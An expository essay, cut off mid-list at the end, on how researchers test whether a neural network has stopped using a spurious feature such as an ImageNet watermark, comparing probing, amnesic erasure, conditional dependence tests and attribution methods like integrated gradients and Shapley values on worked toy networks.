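# What it means for a neural network to stop using a feature

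## What a feature is and what could count as using it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word. Its rules are learned through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The network learns to respond to some properties of its inputs and ignore others. Some of these properties determine the right answer, as a carton's shape makes it a carton. Others only accompany the right answer in the training examples, and researchers call these spurious features, or shortcuts. A network that relies on a shortcut can score well in tests but fail on inputs where the shortcut no longer accompanies the right answer. People therefore look for shortcuts and retrain networks to remove them, and then have to find out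 whether the network has stopped using the feature.

A well-documented case comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) found that VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, used the watermark as evidence for "carton", and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the same strategy in a pretrained version of that network. To try to train this away, Anders and colleagues pasted a copy of the watermark onto a share of the training pictures in every class, so that it no longer indicated the class, and continued training for ten passes through the data. A control network got the same extra training on unaltered pictures. Then they pasted the watermark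 onto every test picture and compared the two networks.

For "carton", the treated network did clearly better on the marked pictures than the control. Heat maps, which spread an answer's score over a picture's pixels, also gave the characters less weight than before. For "garbage truck", where a different watermark sits in the bottom left corner, the weight in the heat maps again moved off the mark, but the treated network was at best very slightly more accurate than the control, because the mark had hardly lowered the accuracy of either. Judged by the heat maps, the network used the garbage-truck watermark and now uses it less, but judged by accuracy, it barely used the watermark in the first place.

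The problem has persisted since VGG-16. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 ImageNet networks and found that Chinese watermarks also affected classes such as "monitor", "broom" and "apron". Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, cite large models that read tissue samples and still encode which scanner a laboratory owned.

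### Features and their carriers

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, between its input and its output. Each number is an activation, and the part of the network that produces it is a unit, or neuron. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another, such as from a name to a later pronoun. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes the stream after layer l as z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where a(l) comes from the attention heads and m(l) from the layer's other block of units.

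Information can be spread across several units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) defines a direction as a weighted combination of activations, for example 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's. The result is a single number that may track something neither unit tracks alone. Researchers turned to directions because units proved hard to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reports that individual units and attention heads each respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations seem to span more than one layer.

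The word "feature" is ambiguous because of this history. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists what researchers who study the insides of networks call features: units, directions and nodes in a circuit. In a neighbouring field, the basic objects are the factors in the world that produced the data. Some papers distinguish what is in the data from what is in the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and has separate terms for the direction that encodes it and for how strongly it is present. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines an input-feature as a function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, regardless of what happens inside the network.

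A feature, in this second sense, is a property of the input that a network may respond to. Its carrier is the unit, attention head or direction whose value tracks it. For example, the watermark is a feature, and a unit whose activation rises whenever the watermark is in the picture is one of its carriers. Philosophers make a similar distinction when they speak of representational vehicles, which, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains, act on one another and ultimately generate a system's behaviour. A feature can have many carriers or none, and one carrier can track several features. A unit can also track the watermark even if nothing later in the network depends on that unit.

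### The network as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the first directly helps determine the second. Researchers in medicine or economics have to guess the arrows, but in a neural network they can read them off the program, which specifies the numbers that go into each calculation. McGrath and colleagues summarize this by saying that the compute graph is the causal graph. The input comes from outside the network, and a fixed function determines each later value from earlier ones.

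An experimenter can stop the network partway through its calculation, overwrite one activation, and let the rest run. The notation do(u = 0) means replacing the function that normally computes u with the constant 0 and recomputing everything downstream. The new value may be zero or an average (ablation), or a value recorded on another input (activation patching).

How much such a change matters depends on what the later parts may do in response. Take a part u that feeds the output y both straight and through a later part v, with

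v = 4 − u and y = 3u + v.

Suppose the input makes u equal to 2. Then v is 2 and y is 8. Now set u to 0.

- Direct effect: hold v at its original value of 2. The output becomes 0 + 2 = 2, a change of −6.
- Total effect: let v respond. It rises to 4, and the output becomes 0 + 4 = 4, a change of −4.
- Indirect effect: let v take its new value of 4 while the output still receives the old u. The output becomes 6 + 4 = 10, a change of +2.

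The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because y is a plain sum, but they may not for other functions. Papers also use these terms differently. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the effect an input has through some part of the network. Their formula takes the output of a normal run and subtracts the output when that part is overwritten and later parts are free to respond. This is the total effect of overwriting the part, but with the opposite sign.

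### Four small networks

We can check an account of use against every arrow in four toy networks, but real networks are too large for this. Let S be 1 if the mark is in the picture, let C be 1 if the object has the right shape, and let each be 0 otherwise. The units are u1 and u2, and an output y of 1 means "carton".

| Network | Units | Output | Values when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route | u1 = S | y = u1 | u1 = 1, y = 1 |
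| Two-copy | u1 = S, u2 = S | y = min(1, u1 + u2) | u1 = 1, u2 = 1, y = 1 |
| Backup | u1 = S, u2 = S(1 − u1) | y = u1 + u2 | u1 = 1, u2 = 0, y = 1 |
| Disconnected | u1 = S | y = C | u1 = 1, y = C |

In the two-copy network, the minimum caps the output, so one active unit gives the same answer as two. In the backup network, u2 stays at 0 on every input as long as u1 works normally, because S is 0 without the mark and 1 − u1 is 0 with it. The disconnected network has a unit that responds to the mark, but that unit has no connection to the output.

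The single-route, two-copy and backup networks all compute y = S, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart, however many pictures are tested. The disconnected network's output differs from theirs only on pictures where mark and shape disagree. In a data set where every carton carries the mark and nothing else does, S always equals C, so all four networks give identical outputs.

### What "stopped using" leaves open

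The claim that a network has stopped using a feature may be about a single picture, the pictures the network will typically meet, or every possible picture. The difference matters even for very simple systems. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier in which the true feature and each shortcut add their weight to a score if they point to the right class and subtract it if they point to the wrong one. A positive score gives the right answer. Suppose the true feature is a shape with weight 3, and the shortcuts are two marks with weight 2 each. When all three point to the right class, the score is 7, and reversing the first mark lowers it to 3, so the answer is still right. If the second mark is already reversed, the score starts at 3, and reversing the first mark lowers it to −1, so the answer becomes wrong. Whether the first mark changes the answer therefore depends on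 the rest of the picture, even though its weight is fixed. Tests on the inside of a network are limited in the same way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a part which proves necessary under the tested conditions may have a substitute on other data.

The claim can also concern one carrier of a feature or the feature as a whole. Bykov and colleagues took DenseNet-161, an ImageNet network, and trained a new last layer for another set of pictures while keeping the original weights fixed. When that layer ignored the 0.5% of units most sensitive to Chinese watermarks, the new outputs became much less sensitive to the marks. The ignored units no longer had any influence, but the watermark could still act through the others. Two carriers of the same feature can also behave differently. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied whether a language model's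 willingness to answer depends on an internal trace of knowing the person or thing in question. They tested a unit of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to split activations into simpler parts) and a direction computed from averages. Both had the same label, but the same tests gave different results for them, so Che and Li tie each conclusion to the intervention that produced it.

To say that a network stopped using a feature implies that it used the feature before, which needs its own evidence. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on a collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures bore a photographer's source tag. The older classifier relied on the tag so heavily that pasting it onto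 a picture of a car changed the answer to "horse", but cutting the tag out of horse pictures left the neural network's decision virtually unchanged. A team that retrained the neural network to remove reliance on the tag, and tested it only afterwards, would have found no reliance and might have credited the retraining.

Comparing the same network before and after training can also mislead, because losing one feature can make the network look more reliant on another. In Alavi's model, suppose the shape has weight 3, one mark has weight 2 and another has weight 4. A picture whose second mark points to the wrong class scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is still right. If training reduces the first mark's weight to zero, the score falls to 3 − 4 = −1, which is wrong. In the version of the model that corresponds to ordinary logistic regression, the second mark's weight does not change. Accuracy on such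 pictures drops only because the first mark, which happened to point to the right class, no longer counts.

### The accounts of use

None of this defines "use" yet. Che and Li separate four claims: that a carrier tracks a concept, that changing the carrier steers behaviour, that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes six levels, from information being present in the activations to an explanation that predicts the results of new interventions, and warns that the levels do not generally imply one another. The main answers in the literature fall into six accounts.

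- On the most permissive account, a network uses whatever features a simple classifier can read from its activations.
- On the account behind heat maps, it uses the features that receive a share of the credit when some method divides the output among inputs or internal parts.
- On the counterfactual account, which Mueller and colleagues trace to the philosopher David Lewis, it uses a feature if the output would have been different had the feature been different.
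- Theories of actual causation, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies to the rating of loan applicants, also count a feature whose removal alone changes nothing, provided it makes a difference once certain other values stay fixed.
- An account in terms of algorithms asks whether the network carries out a procedure in which the feature is one of the variables.
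- The most demanding account for anyone who wants to say "stopped" looks at what could come back: Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, amplify what remains of a shortcut in a retrained network and check whether the old errors return.

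## The view that a network uses what can be read from its activations

Researchers find out what information a network's activations contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. For the watermark, they would run marked and unmarked pictures through VGG-16, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell from them alone which pictures carry the mark. The network's own weights stay fixed. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes f_l(x) for the activations at layer l on input x, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to the property z. Many probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the probe's accuracy on new pictures is clearly higher than the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, the feature is decodable, and on the simplest account of use, the network uses it.

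The best argument for this account is that later layers can act only on what earlier layers make available. VGG-16 takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture and puts out 1,000 scores, so it discards most of its input. If the watermark is still decodable just before the output, it has survived many steps that could have removed it. The argument is stronger if a linear probe can read the feature, because the units of the next layer also compute weighted sums and could pick it up in a single step. The converse looks even safer, and *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

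Neither inference is valid in general. A probe that answers "marked" whenever u1 is 1 gets every picture right in all four example networks, including the disconnected network, whose output ignores S. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, therefore distinguishes a usable format from availability. On its account, a state that cannot influence another part of the system is not usable there, however easy it is to decode.

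A feature can also affect the output through a unit from which no probe can read it. Take a unit that is 1 when a picture has either the mark or a white background, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the marked pictures and half of the unmarked ones have a white background. The unit is then 1 equally often with and without the mark, so no probe on it can detect the mark better than chance. But adding the mark to a picture always changes the unit's value, and if the output copies the unit, the output changes too.

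### What the probe learns by itself

A high score may also come from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, based on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

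A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

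*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. The objection is plausible because the control task assigns random labels to words, so activations that identify the word already contain most of the information the task requires.

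Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from step-by-step reasoning will succeed, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

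Selectivity concerns what the activations contain, though, not what the network does with them. A probe on u1 in the disconnected network would be highly selective, because a single number that is either 0 or 1 cannot store random labels for thousands of pictures.

### Features that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether real networks also encode features that do not help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used the 69,652 training pairs, out of 392,702, in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using other sentences.

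A probe on a network that adds up word vectors was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When a second type of network started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance.

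This weakens the argument from survival. Training does not necessarily remove features that a task does not need, and a network can inherit a decodable feature from an earlier stage. Similarly, a network retrained to ignore a watermark starts from weights that already track the mark.

### Erasing what the probe finds

Elazar and colleagues turn probing into a test of use by erasing the feature and measuring the damage. Their method, amnesic probing, is a kind of ablation that acts on directions:

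1. Train a linear probe for the feature, and take the direction it relies on.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along this direction.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the network on the cleaned activations and record how much worse it does its task.

Suppose a layer has two units and the probe reads the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection replaces the activations h with

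h′ = h − (w·h)w,

where w·h is the weighted sum that the probe computes. Let a marked picture give h = (5, 5) and the same picture without the mark (2, 1). The probe reads 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the first and 2 for the second. Subtracting 7w = (4.2, 5.6) from the first leaves (0.8, −0.6), and subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) from the second also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so nothing after this layer can tell the pictures apart. A later unit that computes 0.8h1 − 0.6h2 is unaffected, because its value was 1 for both pictures and still is. But if the picture's brightness also moved the activations along w, the projection would erase that information too.

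Two controls address such side effects. The first removes the same number of random directions and compares the damage. The second gives the feature's true values back to the network, retrains the last part, and checks whether performance recovers.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, another language model from 2018, and measured how often it predicted the right word. Probes identified where phrases begin and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Erasing this information did not reduce word accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. A probe for broad parts of speech reached 92% accuracy, and erasing that information cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the drop in word accuracy (p = 0.871). A real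 correlation could easily go undetected with only six data points, so the phrase boundary results are better evidence that a decodable feature can be unused.

Even that result depends on the set-up, since the input included the word that BERT had to name. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The test also applies to only one layer at a time, and they suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

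The erasure was crude. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average activation of that class to the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could read about the feature. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent after each erasure, with its accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets. The intact model scores 94.1.

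| Information erased | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so the drops in those cases are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. The newer methods show that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller; for grammatical relations, the loss shrinks from 85 points to between 7 and 15. This criticism applies less to the finding about phrase boundaries, because removing too much should hurt performance even if BERT doesn't use the property, and performance didn't fall.

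Erasing a feature can still fail to reveal that the network uses it. These methods target linear information, so a later layer might use the feature in a nonlinear form. In the backup network, erasing S from u1 makes u2 switch on, so the output doesn't change.

### Testing for use without changing anything

Erasure requires access to the inside of the network. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, proposes a test that needs only three things for each picture: the feature, the network's prediction and the true label. A simple correlation between feature and prediction would not be enough. If most cartons carry the watermark, a network that recognizes cartons by shape alone will also say "carton" more often for marked pictures. The test therefore asks whether the prediction still depends on the feature once the true label is known. Reimers writes the condition for use as

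X ⊥̸ P | L,

that is, feature X and prediction P are statistically dependent given label L.

The justification is a causal graph of the whole learning process. If a feature X and the prediction P are dependent, either X influences P or something else influences both. In this graph, the common influence is the distribution of pictures for each label, which affects P through the training data and through the picture's other features. Comparing only pictures with the same label blocks both paths, so any remaining dependence must come from X influencing P.

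*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) tests this view on a network known to have learned a particular pattern. The network had to distinguish boxes from crosses with a single filter of six pixels, and seven patterns of that size would have worked. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the output. Once the label was held fixed, the output showed a significant dependence only on the pattern that the filter had learned.

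The test also classifies the four example networks correctly if some cartons lack the mark or some other objects have it. Among cartons, the single-route, two-copy and backup networks give 1 with the mark and 0 without it, whereas the disconnected network gives 1 for all of them. But if every carton has the mark and nothing else does, S never varies among pictures with the same label. The test then finds no dependence in any network, although three of them rely entirely on the mark.

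The test can also indicate that a network uses a feature when it does not. Suppose half of the carton pictures have a white background, and the watermark is on 80% of these but only 20% of the rest. A network that responds only to white backgrounds will respond to 80% of the marked cartons and 20% of the unmarked ones, so the test will indicate that it uses the watermark. Reimers discusses the same problem for an object's height and volume, and suggests testing only the part of the height that the volume does not predict. This still cannot distinguish features that can be computed from each other, such as x and exp(x).

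These limits affect the results on skin cancer classifiers. Reimers et al. (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, conclude that the classifiers use the patient's age. A network whose only input is a photograph is not given the age, so it must respond to something in the picture that correlates with age. Results for medical features have also varied. In the 2020 study, a classifier used the symmetry of a lesion to recognize seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not melanoma. Reimers's thesis reports the reverse for other classifiers.

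The greater difficulty in showing that a network has stopped using a feature is that finding no dependence proves little. Reimers notes that effects can cancel out, and that the test can fail when the output depends on a combination of features, as with the unit that responds to either the mark or a white background but not both. Small samples can also hide a dependence. Reimers and colleagues found no significant dependence on the throat and face markings that distinguish two species of sparrow, but they had only 120 pictures.

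The test has nevertheless become a training method. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) penalizes a network during training if its output depends on an unwanted feature among examples with the same label. Earlier methods penalized any dependence, which would also penalize a network that classifies every carton correctly for the right reason.

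### Information, use and error

Philosophers have a related reason for not equating decodability with use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
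- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding includes the second criterion because a representation should help explain why the system succeeds, and the third because it should help explain why the system fails. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly. A probe addresses the first criterion. For the other two, Harding proposes interventions that remove the information or change its value. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

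In the disconnected network, u1 meets the first criterion but fails the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers the third criterion unnecessary and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general. That tie is an advantage when deciding whether a network has stopped using a feature, because the network might stop using a watermark to recognize cartons but keep using it to recognize brooms.

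Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the kind of evidence they need. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy: what goes together, what happens if one intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. Suppose that activations at some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but an earlier layer may encode something else that produces both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations leads to more refusals, then they can control refusal under the tested conditions. The claim that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal with different activations belongs to the third level.

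Probes belong to the first level and erasure to the second. Reimers's test uses evidence from the first level to draw a conclusion about the second, which requires assumptions about how the data arose.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For instance, the papers often described probing results with verbs that suggest a causal role. The count depends on how one reads words like "encodes", which some researchers may use to mean only "decodable". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

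## The view that use is a share of the credit for the output

Attribution, the approach behind heat maps, differs from probing in that it takes the output into account, dividing the output's value among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. On this view, a feature's share of the credit measures how much the network uses it, and the network has stopped using the feature once that share falls to zero.

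One argument for this view is that outputs have many contributors. A score for "carton" may depend on edges, colours and a watermark, so it may make more sense to ask how much the watermark contributes than whether the network uses it. If the shares add up to the score, they account for all of it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness and consider it clearly desirable when the number itself matters, as when a model estimates insurance premiums. Shares are also useful when units are redundant. In the two-copy network, removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. Giving each unit half the credit avoids that conclusion.

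### Dividing the credit

The simplest measure is the gradient, ∂F/∂x_i, which is the rate at which the output F changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives gradient times input:

x_i · ∂F/∂x_i.

For a weighted sum such as F = 3x1 + 2x2, this gives 3x1 and 2x2, which add up to the output. It fails when the output levels off, a problem called saturation. In the two-copy network with the mark present, u1 + u2 is 2, but the output cannot exceed 1. Lowering either unit slightly does not change the output, so both gradients are 0, and the shares add up to 0 although the output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

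Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the two-copy network, with a baseline of 0 for both units, the output rises as the units increase together from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1 as they continue to 1. The gradient for each unit is therefore 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each unit gets a credit of 0.5.

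Shapley values, which come from game theory, add the features one at a time and average over all possible orders. If v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, and T_R is the set of features that precede i in order R, then for n features

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(T_R ∪ {i}) − v(T_R)].

In the two-copy network, the unit added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two orders, so each again gets 0.5.

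Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets some credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature on which the function does not depend gets none.
- **Linearity:** the credit for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their credits.
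- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output on every input give the input features the same credit.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit.

Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features equally. Averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy the axioms. The two methods can disagree. For the function min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values split it equally between x1 and x2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

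The single-route, two-copy and backup networks always give the same output, so under implementation invariance the mark itself gets the same credit in each, which is 1 compared with an unmarked picture. Telling these networks apart requires dividing the credit among their units.

### Credit inside the network

Direct logit attribution does this for language models. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next word. To compute it, the model multiplies the final residual stream h by a list of weights r for that word. Since h is a sum of contributions c_i from the model's parts, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) can split the logit in the same way, if one ignores a rescaling step called layer normalization:

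logit = r · h = Σ_i r · c_i.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the result as a measure of each part's direct effect. In the backup network, whose output is u1 + u2, the same method gives u1 a credit of 1 and u2 a credit of 0. The method can mislead when a part works mainly through later parts. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that the part's direct contribution is then only a side effect.

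Shapley values can take later parts of the network into account. The value of a set T is then the output when the activations of all units outside T are ablated to zero and the rest of the network responds. In the backup network, u1 alone produces an output of 1, and so does u2 alone, because ablating u1 switches u2 on. Each unit therefore gets a share of 0.5, even though u2 stays at 0 on every input while u1 works. If training deleted u2, no output would change and u1 would behave as before, but u1's share would double.

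Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without running every patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, approximates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

where M is the output measure and later parts are free to respond. Exact patching needs a separate run for each part. The approximation needs two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all parts at once. For patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL, with an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving.

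The table shows the results of applying these methods to the example networks on a marked picture. The methods in the first two rows treat the units as separate inputs to the output formula, with zero as the baseline. "Mark removed" starts from a marked picture and patches in activations from an unmarked one, and "mark added" does the reverse.

| Method | Single-route: u1 | Two-copy: u1, u2 | Backup: u1, u2 | Disconnected: u1 |
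|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values over ablations | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, mark removed | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, mark added | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients gives the most sensible numbers here, but only because the units feed the output directly. If u1 reached the output only through a further unit, that unit would get all the credit and u1 none. Attribution patching avoids this problem, and in these small networks its estimates match exact patching. However, its results depend on whether the mark is removed, which tests whether a unit is necessary, or added, which tests whether the unit is sufficient. Nanda regards sufficiency as the stronger evidence. In the two-copy network, the credits for adding the mark sum to 2 for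 an output of 1, so they are not shares of the output.

### Features that occur together

Shapley values for input features require a rule for what "absent" means. Suppose the mark S and the shape C always have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The disconnected network outputs C. For a carton with the mark, S = C = 1.

The conditional rule averages the output over the inputs that have the known values:

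v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T].

The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Knowing S = 1 raises it to 1, because C must then be 1 too, and knowing C = 1 has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.25 on average, and the mark gets half the credit even though the network ignores it.

The interventional rule sets the known features by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do:

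v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)].

Setting S to 1 now leaves the average at 0.5, while setting C to 1 raises it to 1, so the mark's interventional value is 0 and the shape's is 0.5. For the single-route network, which outputs S, the interventional values swap, but the conditional values stay at 0.25 each. On such data, the conditional values are the same whether a network relies entirely on the mark or ignores it.

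*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an equivalent example to argue for the interventional rule. The argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they represent affect one another in the world, so explaining the output means asking what would happen if the inputs were different.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right rule depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so it is more useful to applicants who want to know what to change. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking found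 more of the 40, because it spread credit to genes that the model had left unused in favour of correlated ones. Conditional values can also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature that its developers deliberately left out.

A claim that a network has stopped using a feature is about the network, so the interventional rule fits it better. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers it a serious drawback that the rule runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, which here are shapes without marks and marks without shapes. But the disconnected and single-route networks differ only on such pictures, so a test without them could not show which feature matters.

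Credit can also go to a feature that carries no information about the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider two measurements, x1 = z + η and x2 = η, where z is the right answer and η is unrelated noise. x1 could be the brightness of an object and x2 the brightness of the lighting. Subtracting x2 from x1 cancels the noise and recovers z exactly, even though x2 alone cannot predict z. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor variable. They show that gradients and several other methods give credit to suppressors, while a method based on each feature's covariance with the output does not.

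They count such credit as a mistake, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the right answer. But the credit is correct as a measure of use. If z = 1 and η = 3, the output is 4 − 3 = 1, and setting x2 to 0 changes it to 4. Reimers's test would miss this, because the output always equals the label and so cannot vary once the label is known. Credit for a watermark can therefore show that the network responds to it without showing that the network uses it as evidence for a class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly concludes that changing a suppressor may alter a model's output without affecting the real-world outcome the model is meant to predict.

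### Why low credit does not show that a feature is unused

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit on what credit can reveal. Imagine someone who sees only the credit given to a feature and has to decide between two hypotheses about the network's behaviour near a particular input. For a watermark, the first could be that small changes in its pixels have no effect on the output, and the second that they change it by at least some amount ε. The theorem makes three assumptions:

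- The attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both are. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered.
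- The possible networks include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside this range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

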